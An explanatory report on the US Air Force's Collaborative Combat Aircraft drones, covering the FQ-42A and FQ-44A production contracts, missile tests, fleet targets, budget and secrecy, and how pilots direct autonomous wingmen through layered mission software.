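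The contracts cover the first three lots, or production batches. Helfrich said each company's share would depend partly on how well it delivers "capability at speed and scale", but didn't say how the Air Force would divide the lots. The Air Force may order more lots later, but only from these two companies, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force picks Anduril, General Atomics to build first operational CCA drones*. By summer 2027, it will choose the main supplier of mission autonomy, the software that turns a commander's orders into tactics.

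The Air Force committed to production before either aircraft had fired a missile and before it had chosen the software. TWZ's *USAF Orders Both General Atomics’ FQ-42 And Anduril’s FQ-44 Into Production* takes the early decision as a sign of how important the service considers CCAs. The decision is also risky, because engineers who find a fault late may have to fix finished aircraft. Helfrich says the production aircraft are fundamentally the same as the prototypes, which reduces the risk. The service was waiting for the fiscal 2027 budget before awarding the first lot.

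Buying two designs also means that a fault in one would ground only part of the fleet. After a YFQ-42A crashed in April 2026, test flights of that type stopped for over a month. However, a second design needs its own production line and spare parts.

### How the two aircraft differ

General Atomics emphasises stealth. The FQ-42A carries missiles in an internal bay, and General Atomics' *GA-ASI and USAF Complete Weapons Shot Using YFQ-42 CCA* (2026) cites advantages in "stealth, aerodynamics, and structural protection". A missile under a wing reflects radar and adds drag. The FQ-42A can also carry weapons externally, according to UA.News' *US Vengeance drone fires AIM-120 from internal bay for first time*, but this makes it less stealthy.

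Anduril's aircraft carries its missiles on one attachment point under each wing (45eNord.ca, *Le « drone de chasse » YFQ-44A Fury a tiré son premier missile*, 2026). Anduril vice president Mark Shushnar told DefenseScoop that the aircraft can use short runways, keep up with crewed fighters and fight much farther from its base than they can, but he gave no numbers. In 2025 the Air Force published a combat radius (how far an aircraft can fly out, fight and still return) of more than 700 nautical miles for both types.

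| | FQ-42A Vengeance | FQ-44A Fury |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | General Atomics | Anduril |
| Origin | XQ-67A research aircraft | Fury, a design for a mock enemy in pilot training, which Anduril acquired in 2023 |
| Design emphasis | Stealth; a modular body that engineers can adapt | Range, short runways and ease of production |
| Weapons | AIM-120 missiles, in an internal bay or outside | AIM-120 missiles, outside only |
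| Expected missile load | Two | Two, if each attachment point holds one |
| Published performance | Combat radius above 700 nautical miles | Combat radius above 700 nautical miles |
| Withheld performance | Top speed, radar signature, sensor range | Top speed, radar signature, sensor range |
| Price | Below about $30 million; exact figure classified | Below about $30 million; exact figure classified |

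The expected load of two AIM-120s for the FQ-42A comes from Defence Blog's *Future combat drone debuts at Beale AFB*, which described a full-scale model in June 2025. The load matters to the case planners have made for these aircraft, because the reusable CCA in the Mitchell Institute's 2023 wargame carried six AIM-120s. A pair of those added twelve missiles to a fighter's own, while a pair of the real aircraft would add about four. The real aircraft are closer to the game's expendable type in missile load, though not in price. They may still be useful as forward sensors and decoys, but anyone who cites the wargame in favour of the present fleet should account for the smaller load.

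### Carrying and firing a missile

The Air Force entered the weapons integration phase in February 2026, according to the Air Force Test Center's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft program progresses through deliberate weapons integration testing* (2026). The phase began with captive carry, in which an aircraft flies with a missile attached but doesn't release it. A YFQ-44A carried an inert AIM-120 so engineers could measure how the extra weight and drag affected its handling.

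Engineers then checked the data link between the aircraft and the missile. The U.S. Air Force says they also verified in simulation that the aircraft carried out an operator's commands precisely. A fault in either could send a missile to the wrong place or leave it on the wing. After these checks, the YFQ-44A fired its first missile in July.

The YFQ-42A followed with its own missile launch in November, at the Navy's China Lake range in California. This launch was mechanically harder because the aircraft had to open its weapons bay and get the missile safely clear of the fuselage.

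Neither launch involved a physical target. According to Indian Defense News' *Collaborative Combat Aircraft History* (2026), both types are due to take part in December in Emerald Flag, an exercise where the Air Force can try them with more of its existing forces.

### The exercise at Creech

Specialists carry out a missile test after a great deal of preparation, but in a war ordinary ground crews would have to refuel and rearm the aircraft quickly, perhaps at a small airfield within range of enemy missiles. The Air Force's answer to that threat is to spread aircraft over many bases so that an enemy can't destroy them all at once, an approach it calls Agile Combat Employment. In July 2026 it tried this approach with YFQ-44As at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada.

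The Experimental Operations Unit, which works out how to use CCAs, ran the exercise over several days. Its members flew the aircraft, serviced and refuelled them, loaded inert AIM-120s and then launched the aircraft again (Military Embedded Systems, *Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations exercise*, 2026). The YFQ-44As also flew alongside crewed aircraft and took part in simulated scenarios. The unit assessed how much equipment and support the aircraft would need at a remote base. Dutch air force personnel attended the exercise.

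Officials from the Air Force's operational test centre watched the exercise and collected data. The centre's commander, Brigadier General Jesse Friedel, said that exercises like this can inform decisions about fielding "well ahead of the normal process", according to MeriTalk's *Air Force Tests Collaborative Combat Aircraft in Operational Exercise*. They let testers see earlier how the aircraft work when operated by the people who will use them.

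The exercise addressed one of the main worries from the wargames, that Chinese missiles would destroy many American aircraft on the ground. It is hard to tell how far it settled the matter, because the public accounts mention "multiple sorties" but not the turnaround times or crew sizes that would show whether a handful of people on an island could keep the aircraft flying. Creech is also an established drone base, with far better facilities than most places where the Air Force would want to disperse the aircraft.

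### From 150 aircraft to 500

In June 2026 Meink said that the Air Force could "procure" more than 150 combat-capable CCAs by the end of the decade. Helfrich told reporters that it had to "deliver" that many by then, which is stricter because a factory may need a year or more to finish an aircraft after the order.

Three months later Meink set the goal of at least 500 aircraft in service by 2032, which Trevithick (2026), in *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*, calls a step up from the Air Force's recently stated plans. Going from 150 aircraft at the end of 2030 to 500 at the end of 2032 would require deliveries of 175 a year. That is roughly five times the rate needed to reach the first 150, which is about 33 a year counting from the production contracts. The increase would be smaller if deliveries ran well ahead of the earlier target.

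Meink acknowledged that this would require more resources from Congress and industry. The 500 is therefore best read as an ambition, unlike the 150, which is backed by contracts.

The new target also leaves largely open which aircraft the Air Force will buy. UA.News reports that all 500 would come from Increment 1, which would mean only FQ-42As and FQ-44As. That is plausible because the next round has no timetable. The target does not include the roughly 500 other drones that the Air Force wants to succeed the MQ-9 Reaper. Meink expects those drones to cost less than CCAs.

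Anduril's first production aircraft came off its assembly line in July 2026. *USAF receives FQ-42 Vengeance as CCA programme advances* (Singsit, 2026) reports that the Air Force took delivery of an FQ-42 at Creech in September. General Atomics says it is building aircraft with its own money while the government works out its funding plans. The company is counting on orders and would bear some of the loss if they came late.

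### Increment 2 and Northrop Grumman's aircraft

The Air Force announced in late 2025 that nine companies would receive money to develop ideas for Increment 2, the second round of CCAs. Defense One reports that in June 2026 Helfrich had no timeline for the competition. He said the service was still working out what it needed, using what it had learned from both rounds. It could reasonably choose a cheaper aircraft, whose loss would be easier to accept, or one with longer range or more missiles, to make up for the limits of the first two aircraft.

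Increment 1 uses engines that were already on the market, because the Air Force wanted to save time. In February 2026 it hired four teams to begin designing new engines for Increment 2 and other uncrewed aircraft (Edwards, 2026, *Air Force Awards 4 Engine Development Contracts for Future Collaborative Combat Aircraft*). A spokesperson said that the engines would come in different power classes, which may mean that the service hasn't settled on a single size of aircraft. GE Aerospace and Kratos are working together on an engine for small CCAs under a $12.4 million contract.

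Northrop Grumman has built a jet called Talon, which it unveiled on 4 December 2025. The Air Force designated it the YFQ-48A less than three weeks later and called it a "strong contender" in the CCA programme, Military Times reports. Northrop officials thought their first CCA design might have failed because of its cost, so they simplified it. They say Talon is about 1,000 pounds lighter than the first design, has half as many parts and takes 30 percent less time to build.

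The Air Force gave Northrop's self-financed CCA a military designation, the first for any CCA other than the two it was paying to develop. The designation showed official interest but was not an order. In June 2026 the service passed over the aircraft for Increment 1, so Northrop now needs to win a place in Increment 2 or find a foreign buyer.

### The Navy and the Marine Corps

The Marine Corps expects its first CCAs in 2029. It has chosen the MQ-58 Valkyrie, a version of the cheap research jet made by Kratos, which was not among the Air Force's five companies in 2024. The Marines will therefore be trying out an aircraft closer to the low-cost kind that some argue a CCA should be. The Navy's programme was still "very much in its infancy" in June 2026, TWZ reports, although the Navy had landed the X-47B on a carrier 13 years earlier. Both services are coordinating closely with the Air Force,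 and A-GRA, the government-owned software standard behind the CCA, now extends beyond the Air Force's programme. If it works as intended, software written for an FQ-42A could also run on a Navy or Marine aircraft, with some adaptation.

### What is still secret

When Kendall announced the two programmes, he expected to acknowledge them and say little more. The Air Force has since disclosed much more about the fighter's companion. It has named the aircraft and their makers, released photographs, announced missile tests and given its fleet targets in speeches.

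The exact price is still classified. The Air Force has also withheld the value of the production contracts and the number of aircraft in each lot, according to Military Times' *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't confirm that a CCA costs less than a third of an F-35, or judge which of the two designs is better value. They also can't tell how well either aircraft avoids radar detection or how far away it can detect an enemy. The secrecy is easy to justify because an adversary would want these details, but the same details determine whether a fighter pilot gains much from having a CCA alongside.

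Some of the gaps exist because the Air Force hasn't decided yet. The division of orders between the two companies depends on how they perform, and the requirements for Increment 2 are still changing. The Air Force has named no uncrewed companion for the B-21 bomber, and neither Kendall nor Davis ruled one out, so it is impossible to tell whether the service is undecided or keeping its plans secret.

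## How is a classified combat aircraft paid for, and what has been spent?

Congress pays for the CCA mostly through open budget lines, but the Air Force keeps the exact price and the size of each order secret. The service has spent almost $1.91 billion developing the aircraft since fiscal year 2024, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Wants Nearly $1 Billion to Start Buying CCAs in 2027*. It asked for about $2.58 billion more for fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. Press reports gave a figure of $2.37 billion because they left out part of the request.

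### From a request to a contract

The money for a weapon goes through three stages each year, and the figure can change at every one.

1. **Request.** The President asks Congress for money. In 2026 the White House sent the overall totals on 3 April, and the Pentagon sent the amounts for individual programmes on 21 April.
2. **Authorisation.** The Armed Services Committees of the House and the Senate write the National Defense Authorization Act. It sets policy and approves a level of funding for each programme, but it doesn't normally provide the money.
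3. **Appropriation.** The Appropriations Committees write the law that provides the money. The Air Force can then sign contracts against it.

Both chambers must pass the same text before either bill can become law, so the figures in the first drafts are only proposals and can differ widely from the final amount. For 2026, the Air Force requested $111.4 million for CCA research through this regular process. The Congressional Research Service reports that the House passed an appropriations bill with $494.9 million and the Senate passed an authorisation bill with $789.4 million. The final law provided $150.6 million.

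Other documents help explain the two high figures. The House's number matches the 2026 figure in the Air Force's plan from the year before. The Senate's is exactly the $111.4 million request plus $678 million that Congress had already provided by another route.

That route is reconciliation, a budget procedure that lets the Senate pass certain bills by a simple majority. The 2025 reconciliation act gave about $152 billion to national defence. Lawmakers didn't attach the usual report linking each sum to a budget line, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026). Jules Hurst, then the Pentagon's acting finance chief, said reconciliation money gives the department more flexibility about when to commit it. Budget documents call this money "mandatory" and regular funding "discretionary".

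The administration wants $350 billion of its $1.45 trillion defence budget for 2027 to come through reconciliation. None of that $350 billion is for CCA, which makes the CCA request safer than some others. For example, 14 of the 38 F-35s that the Air Force wants to buy in 2027 depend on a reconciliation bill.

Budget documents also separate research from procurement. In its annual book of weapon costs, the Department of Defense (2026) explains that research money pays for developing and testing equipment and software, while procurement money covers everything needed to deliver a usable item, including the first spare parts. The Air Force therefore paid for the first CCA prototypes with research money and buys production aircraft with procurement money. Work on the software that flies them will stay in the research budget, which helps explain why the Air Force asked for more research money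 in the same year that it started buying aircraft.

Neither account covers fuel, hangars or the people who maintain the aircraft. The totals below therefore include only the cost of developing and buying CCAs, and the full cost will be higher.

### What secrecy changes

Classified programmes go through the same three stages, but fewer people see the figures. The committees put the details in a classified annex to their reports. To see ordinary classified information, a person needs a security clearance and a need to know. A special access programme adds limits, often a list of approved people.

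There are three kinds of special access programme. The government admits that an *acknowledged* programme exists and may publish its budget, but keeps its technology and performance secret. It does not admit that an *unacknowledged* programme exists, so the money has to appear under another name or inside a larger total. A *waived* programme is an unacknowledged one that the Secretary of Defense has exempted from the normal reports to Congress.

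Section 119 of title 10 of the US Code requires the Secretary of Defense to report to Congress each year on special access programmes. The report goes to the Armed Services and Appropriations Committees of both chambers and to the Appropriations subcommittees on defence. It describes each programme, its milestones, its past costs and its estimated total cost. The Pentagon must also notify these committees of a new programme and wait 30 days before starting it.

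For a waived programme, the Secretary gives the information only to the chair and the senior minority member of each committee. He must justify each waiver to them separately. Some members of Congress therefore oversee even the most secret programme, but the others may vote on a total without knowing that it includes the programme.

Kendall's 2021 phrase, "acknowledged classified programs", fits the first kind, but it doesn't establish that either programme had special access status, because an ordinary classified programme can also be acknowledged.

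The public budget gives some idea of how much research spending is classified. The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026) lists the research requests for 2027 line by line. (The Defense Department has used "Department of War" as a second name since September 2025.) The last line for the Air Force is "Classified Programs", at $29.1 billion. That is 39 percent of the $74.2 billion the service requested for research, and one and a half times what the same line received in 2026.

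The 39 percent is the classified share of Air Force research funding, not of everything the service buys. It also overstates how much the Air Force spends on its own secret aircraft, because its budget has long included money for other agencies, among them intelligence agencies.

Other budget lines are public but have very little detail. The research list includes $35.1 million for "Special Program Applications" and about $0.1 million for "THRESHER". An item named "Pale Ale" received $5.9 million in the 2025 procurement budget. The Air Force's research line numbers also skip from 214 to 218 and from 220 to 226. The missing numbers may belong to items that appear only in the classified version.

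The B-21 bomber's budget is only partly public. The Pentagon publishes how much it is requesting, $6.1 billion for 2027, but not how many bombers the money would buy. The research funding still appears under the bomber's old working title, "Long Range Strike - Bomber".

No line in the Air Force's public research list for 2027 names an uncrewed companion for the B-21. This is weak evidence that none exists, since $29.1 billion could easily include funding for one.

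### How the CCA got its own budget line

The Air Force first budgeted for uncrewed aircraft to accompany its new fighter under Next Generation Air Dominance (NGAD), the programme to replace the F-22. In June 2022 NGAD was still classified, and uncrewed aircraft were one of four technologies that the Air Force acknowledged it covered. Congress had provided about $4.2 billion for NGAD since 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Air Force Next-Generation Air Dominance Program* (2022). The Air Force wanted another $1.66 billion for 2023 and planned to spend $11.7 billion over the following four years. These figures do not show how much was for uncrewed aircraft.

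The Air Force's 2025 budget request, submitted in 2024, showed how NGAD's funding would be divided. CCAs would receive $557 million of the $3.3 billion for 2025, or 17 percent, and their share would rise to 35 percent by 2029. They would receive about $8.9 billion in total from 2025 to 2029.

The Air Force then paused its plan to award a contract for the crewed fighter. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Senate Appropriations Committee responded by recommending that the CCA money move from the NGAD budget line to a separate line. The Air Force made the transfer in the 2025 budget. Contract details are still unavailable at the budget documents' level of classification, according to the summary of those documents in HigherGov's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft*.

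The table compares the 2025 plan with what came later. All figures are in millions of dollars.

| Fiscal year | Five-year plan in the 2025 request | Later requests and funding |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 557 | 711.7 from the regular budget, plus 678 from the reconciliation act |
| 2026 | 495 | 804.4 requested, counting the same 678 |
| 2027 | 1,655 | 2,578.8 requested |
| 2028 | 3,046 | No request yet |
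| 2029 | 3,106 | No request yet |

The $678 million appears in both the 2025 and 2026 rows because Congress provided it in the 2025 reconciliation act, but the Air Force included it in its 2026 budget. The 2026 figure of $804.4 million consists of that money, the $111.4 million research request and $15 million for procurement. Adding the two rows counts the $678 million twice and gives $2,194 million, when the correct total is $1,516 million.

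In the regular budget for 2026, the Air Force requested $111.4 million for CCA research, down from the $557 million it had requested a year earlier. The request fell because the Air Force had moved most of the programme's funding to reconciliation.

The $804.4 million was a request, and Congress provided more. The Pentagon's book of weapon costs lists $900.5 million for 2026, though it uses a slightly broader definition of the programme. Amounts can also change after Congress votes, because the Pentagon moves money between programmes during the year. The research list records $688.5 million as the actual CCA figure for 2025, about $23 million less than the $711.7 million in the table.

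In April 2026, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported a total of $1.91 billion. The research list gives $688.5 million for 2025 and $827.3 million for 2026, which would leave about $394 million for 2024. The total therefore seems to include the whole research budget for fiscal 2026, which was only half over at the time, so it is safer to describe the money as "provided" than as "spent".

In the 2027 row, the five-year plan covers only research, while the request also includes procurement. The request for the CCA research line is $1,374 million, about $281 million below the plan. The total request exceeds the plan because the Air Force now wants to buy aircraft as well.

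The table does not cover all the funding. In April 2026 the Netherlands became the first ally to commit funding, for two aircraft, according to Military Times' *From prototypes to production* (2026). The aircraft will remain American property and fly with the Air Force's experimental unit in Nevada.

### Checking the 2027 request

Press reports in April put the 2027 total at $2.37 billion, and listed $996.5 million for procurement, $150 million for advance procurement and about $1.37 billion for research. Those three amounts add up to about $2.52 billion, roughly $150 million more than the reported total. The advance procurement money is probably either included in one of the other two amounts or left out of the total.

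The likely explanation is advance procurement, which pays for parts that take a long time to make, so that a factory can start on the next year's aircraft early. The 2027 request includes such money for aircraft that the Air Force will buy in 2028, and this could in principle be part of the $996.5 million.

The Department of War's *Procurement Programs (P-1)* (2026) lists $996.528 million for the aircraft on one line and $150.5 million for advance procurement on the next. Neither amount includes the other, since the lines in the combat aircraft category add up exactly to its total when both are counted in full.

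The total reported in the press, $2,370.3 million, is the sum of the aircraft line and the CCA research line ($1,373.74 million), without advance procurement. Including advance procurement, the request is $2,520.8 million.

The Pentagon's own total, $2,578.8 million, is another $58 million higher. Nearly all of the difference is a separate research line, "Autonomous Collaborative Platforms", at $57.2 million. This line and the CCA research line add up to the $1,431.0 million that the Pentagon's book shows for CCA research.

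| Item in the 2027 request | $ million | In the press total? | In the Pentagon's total? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying aircraft | 996.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Advance procurement for 2028 | 150.5 | No | Yes |
| CCA research | 1,373.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomous Collaborative Platforms research | 57.2 | No | Yes |
| Remaining difference | Under 1 | No | Yes |
| **Total** | | **2,370.3** | **2,578.8** |

The same two research lines match the Pentagon's figure very closely for 2027, but they total $6 million or $7 million more than its figures for 2025 and 2026, so some small adjustment must be missing.

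The year after advance procurement, when the Air Force buys the aircraft, the budget shows their full cost and then subtracts what Congress has already paid. The B-21's 2027 procurement line, for example, starts at $3,092.6 million and subtracts the $862.0 million paid the year before, leaving $2,230.6 million of new money. Anyone who adds the full cost to the previous year's advance payment counts the $862.0 million twice. The $150.5 million for CCAs should appear as a similar subtraction in 2028.

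The documents don't give the number of CCAs the money would buy. Air & Space Forces Magazine calculated that it would cover around 40 if each cost just under $25 million, and Military Times cited analysts who expected roughly 30. Either number would roughly match the pace needed for the first 150 aircraft by the end of the decade. Dividing the aircraft line by 30 gives about $33 million each, above the $30 million target, but the line may also pay for spare parts and other support, so the programme hasn't necessarily missed its target. In March, Colonel Timothy Helfrich said the aircraft was costing less than $30 million.

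### What Congress did with the request

The House passed its authorisation bill on 22 July 2026. MeriTalk reports that the bill would cut CCA research by nearly $137 million. That is about a tenth of the main research line and is consistent with Congressional Research Service figures, which show the House bill authorising $2.44 billion for the programme against a request of $2.58 billion. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved the full request. The House Appropriations Committee, whose bill would provide actual money, proposed $2.54 billion.

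These differences are small for a programme whose budget would almost triple in a year, and none of the three versions would stop the Air Force from buying its first production aircraft. All of these figures were still requests and proposals as of 3 September 2026, because Congress had passed neither the authorisation act nor the defence appropriations act for 2027.

A delay in passing the 2027 appropriations act would affect CCAs more than earlier delays did. When a fiscal year starts without an appropriations act, Congress usually passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that continues funding at about the previous year's level. These laws generally forbid the Pentagon to start new production. Congress funded the whole of 2025 this way, and the President signed the 2026 act only on 3 February, four months into the fiscal year. CCA procurement funding was about $16 million in 2026,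 compared with more than $1.1 billion in the 2027 request, and the first production lot depends on the larger sum.

### Does the secrecy do more good than harm?

The case for secrecy is strong where it protects the design. If Chinese engineers knew how the aircraft reflects radar at different frequencies, they could adjust their radars to detect it. If they knew how its software reacts to a threat, they could set traps for it. Both sides need years to develop new equipment, so even a secret that lasts a few years may be valuable. Spending figures can also help an enemy, since a sudden rise in procurement money shows roughly when to expect more aircraft.

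Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to notice a programme going wrong. In 2022 some members of Congress worried that developing NGAD in secret would raise its cost and cause other problems, because the Pentagon's inspector general and GAO would have limited oversight. The Congressional Research Service noted that cost growth during development had led to smaller fleets of the F-22 and the B-2 bomber. The Air Force bought 183 F-22s at an average of $191.6 million each. Similar cost growth would defeat the purpose of the CCA.

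It is difficult to test whether secrecy itself raises costs. The Pentagon says the B-21 programme delivered on schedule in 2025 and shows "disciplined program execution". That would be a good counterexample, but outsiders cannot check it because the relevant details are classified.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), published in July, shows why independent checks are useful. It reviewed 104 of the Pentagon's most expensive weapon programmes and found that the average time major programmes take to deliver a capability had risen to more than 12 years. The Pentagon has a faster track, meant to produce a prototype or a fielded weapon within five years. Of 40 programmes that joined it between 2018 and 2025, 18 started with immature technology. Nine programmes that began with several immature technologies made only limited progress in developing them.

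GAO recommended that fast-track programmes either begin with mature technology or develop the immature parts separately. The Pentagon agreed, but GAO says the department has accepted many earlier recommendations without fully carrying them out.

The assessment has no individual entry for the CCA. GAO selects programmes by cost and stage of development, so the omission may not be due to secrecy. The CCA's airframes and off-the-shelf engines come fairly close to what GAO recommends, but its mission autonomy software is less mature.

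Buying the software under separate contracts also resembles GAO's advice to develop immature technology separately. It works only if the aircraft are useful with the software available on delivery. Otherwise, the Air Force will have paid for aircraft that have to wait for better software. The software is also the hardest part for outsiders to judge, and the secrecy extends to the Pentagon's reviews of autonomous weapons, which a later section covers.

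Congress has asked for more information, but mainly through briefings. For 2026, the House Armed Services Committee requested a briefing on the CCA's missions, its controls for human operators and the move to full production. The Senate committee asked how the aircraft would work with the F-35 and with reserve units. House appropriators asked for a briefing every three months. Briefings can help members control costs without revealing anything to China, but they do little to inform public debate about where to base the aircraft or how many to buy.

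The Air Force could probably publish more about its spending without revealing much about the design. It has already announced how many aircraft it wants and by when, so Chinese planners would learn little from the number in a single production lot. With that number and the value of the contracts, outsiders could work out a rough average price and track it from year to year. The Air Force may have a commercial reason to withhold these figures, since General Atomics and Anduril are competing for shares of each lot and either could use the other's price when bidding. That would justify withholding each company's price, but the Air Force could still publish an average for the two.

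## How does a pilot direct an aircraft that flies itself?

A pilot gives a CCA a task, such as patrolling a stretch of sky, and onboard software determines how to do it. That software connects the CCA's controls to the pilot's radio and display.

### From the control surfaces up to the cockpit

The flight controls are the lowest layer. Computers measure the aircraft's speed, tilt and rate of turn many times a second, and move the control surfaces to produce the right turn or climb. Flight autonomy, the layer above, keeps the aircraft stable, within its limits and on its route. It needs no information about the enemy, and can work from an instruction as simple as a point on the map, a height and a speed.

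Mission autonomy is software that turns the pilot's order into tactics. It combines the order with the aircraft's position, fuel and sensor readings, then sends the aircraft points to fly to and settings for its sensors. If the order is to patrol, the software chooses the pattern, decides where to point the sensors and reacts when something appears. Its role is the same whether engineers write the tactics by hand or train the software in simulation.

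The pilot and the aircraft communicate over a radio connection called the data link. Because the aircraft flies itself, the link can carry short messages instead of continuous steering commands. The pilot sends orders, and the aircraft sends back its position, fuel state and target tracks. A delay of a second or two matters much less than it would if the pilot were steering by remote control, but a longer loss leaves the aircraft with only the orders it already has. The pilot uses a cockpit display to see what the aircraft is doing and choose the next order.

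Different companies can supply different layers, as they did in a Navy project in August 2025. The project used the BQM-177A, a fast target drone, as a cheap substitute for a combat aircraft. According to Shield AI (2025), Kratos updated the vehicle's control software, Shield AI provided its Hivemind mission autonomy, and CTSi built the operator's planning and control interface.

Mission autonomy is the layer that could in principle release a weapon by itself. It has the target's track and can calculate when the aircraft is in position to fire, information that flight autonomy doesn't need. If mission autonomy can also send the release command, which it presumably must do to carry out the firing steps, then only a check for the pilot's consent prevents it from firing by itself.

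The Air Force has not disclosed where that check takes place. If it is part of the mission autonomy software, the company that wrote the tactics also maintains the safeguard, and a faulty update could break both. A separate device could instead keep the weapons locked until consent arrives over the link, which would let the Air Force replace the mission software without changing the lock.

### Why the government owns the interface

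The Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA) is the standard for connecting mission autonomy to an aircraft. A consortium developed it, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*, and the government owns it. Its purpose is to avoid "vendor lock", according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* (2026). If the aircraft's manufacturer owned the interface, the Air Force would have to rely on that company for every change in tactics, and the company could set the price.

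With a common interface, the Air Force can put another company's software on an aircraft it already owns, or put the same software on another aircraft. It can also upgrade the software and the aircraft on different schedules, which Shield AI (2026) presents as one of the main benefits.

On 12 February 2026 the Air Force announced that RTX Collins Aerospace's software worked on General Atomics' YFQ-42A and that Shield AI's worked on Anduril's YFQ-44A. It said both companies had begun semi-autonomous flight tests. That may have been slightly premature, because Shield AI was still preparing for flights that it expected "in the coming months", according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Shield AI Selected as Mission Autonomy Provider for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*.

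Collins's Sidekick software carried out commands from an operator on the ground for more than four hours, Military Times (2026) reported. Shield AI announced Hivemind's first flight on the YFQ-44A on 26 February. The test covered mid-flight changes to the mission and some initial behaviours, according to *Autonomy software flight test completed on YFQ-44A aircraft by Shield AI* (Taylor, 2026).

Colonel Timothy Helfrich said the work proved that the Air Force was not tied to a single vendor. The two pairings alone don't quite prove that, since each software program ran on only one type of aircraft. The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A CCA Tests Shield AI’s Hivemind and Anduril’s Lattice AIs* (2026) describes better evidence, a flight in which one YFQ-44A used both Hivemind and Anduril's own Lattice. Hivemind had also flown the Navy's target drone through interfaces that follow A-GRA, so it has worked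 on at least two very different aircraft.

Swapping software still takes work. Anduril (2026) says its team spent several months with Shield AI's engineers fitting Hivemind to the YFQ-44A. Later swaps may go faster, but two aircraft with a common interface can still differ in how tightly they turn and how quickly they burn fuel, and the tactics have to allow for those differences.

### Who supplies the mission software

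On 17 June 2026, the day it ordered the aircraft into production, the Air Force gave baseline contracts for mission autonomy to six companies: Anduril, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI. The contracts run for six years, during which the Air Force can buy software licences from any of the six.

Only Anduril, Collins and Shield AI also received production options, which fund the first of two six-month competitive phases. The U.S. Air Force will judge progress after the first phase, make a second round of awards, and pick a primary provider for Increment 1 by summer 2027. If the first phase began with the June awards, it ends in mid-December 2026.

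A company receives its full licence fee only if its software meets its users' needs. User feedback and the software's "combat performance" help determine the payment. The Air Force has not explained how it will measure combat performance in peacetime, though the measure could affect how much Shield AI, Collins and Anduril are paid.

Shield AI hopes that the Air Force will eventually fly a mission, update the software overnight and fly again the next day, according to UA.News' *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time*. That would be useful in a war, because an enemy who found a weakness in the tactics could exploit it for only a day or so. But testers would have only one night to examine a new version of the software that positions the aircraft for a shot.

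### An intercept, step by step

Suppose an F-22 pilot orders a CCA to patrol an area and an unknown jet approaches. The Air Force has published no procedure for this. In the table, a person decides on every weapon release, as the Air Force has publicly promised, and the rest is inferred from what each layer does.

| Step | The human decides | The software decides | Not public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Planners set the boundaries, the rules for firing and the orders that the pilot can give | Nothing yet | The list of orders, and which limits a pilot can change in flight |
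| Patrol | Where to patrol, and perhaps for how long | The pattern, height and speed, and where to point the sensors | How much detail the pilot's order must contain |
| Detection | Whether the contact deserves attention | Which sensor readings belong to the same object, and where it is heading | How far away the aircraft can detect a jet |
| Identification | Whether the jet is hostile | Possibly a suggested label | Whether the software suggests labels, and what evidence the pilot sees |
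| Intercept | Whether to send the aircraft, and how much risk to accept | The route, the speed and the firing position | How close it may go without further permission |
| Attack | Whether to shoot at this jet | The exact moment of release, and the steps of firing | How long permission lasts, and what cancels it |
| Afterwards | Whether to shoot again or call the aircraft back | The route home or back to the patrol | Whether one permission can cover a second missile |

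The time between the pilot's permission and the weapon's release could be important. Two jets flying towards each other at 480 knots each get 16 nautical miles closer every minute. If the pilot approves the attack at 48 miles and the aircraft fires at 32, a minute passes in which the other jet may turn for home or another crew may recognise it as friendly. A well-designed system would let the pilot cancel, and would perhaps cancel by itself if the target's behaviour changed sharply. Whether the CCA does either is not public.

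The pilot could also give permission in the patrol order, perhaps half an hour before the enemy appears, by telling the aircraft to attack any fighter that crosses a certain line. This would need the same layers and largely the same messages. Who chooses the target therefore depends on which orders the pilot can select on the display and when the software requires consent.

The Navy flew a similar intercept at its Point Mugu range in California on 11 December 2025. Hivemind controlled two real BQM-177As, while a virtual F/A-18 fighter acted as leader and ordered them to defend patrol areas. Two simulated enemy aircraft then tried to enter those areas. *U.S. Navy Demonstrates AI-Enabled Autonomy for Future Collaborative Combat Aircraft*, a Navy statement published by Southern Maryland News Net, says the drones "responded according to their mission tasking". That could mean anything from turning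 towards the intruders to a simulated shot, and the statement does not mention anyone approving an attack.

### Four flights over the desert and the test ranges

An F-22 pilot first directed a drone from the cockpit on 21 October 2025, over the Nevada Test and Training Range. The drone was an MQ-20 Avenger, the General Atomics jet that had carried Skyborg's software in 2021. Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025) reports that General Atomics worked with Lockheed Martin and the electronics company L3Harris. According to SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots*, the flight used company money and Lockheed's Skunk Works division led it.

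The pilot gave orders on a tablet, and they passed through a computing module on the F-22 that makes it easier to add new software. L3Harris radios on both aircraft carried the orders to the drone. Australian Aviation's *US Air Force demonstrates manned-unmanned teaming capabilities* says the pilot took the MQ-20 through "a specific mission profile", which suggests the flight was scripted. TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission* describes the flight as a mock combat mission. The flight showed mainly that the radios, the tablet and the drone's software could work together.

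The next test was in February 2026 at Edwards Air Force Base, and this time the Air Force ran it with General Atomics. One F-22 again directed one MQ-20, but government-owned autonomy software on the fighter and a new pilot interface from Autonodyne replaced the tablet setup. The pilot changed the drone's route, ordered it to fly patrols and gave it simulated threats to engage, according to The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (2026).

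These are most of the orders in the intercept above. David Alexander, the president of General Atomics' aircraft business, said that the drone had carried out the pilot's commands and had also used its own sensors to "make independent decisions", but he didn't specify which ones. The test also gave little evidence of how either CCA would perform, because the MQ-20 is only a stand-in for them.

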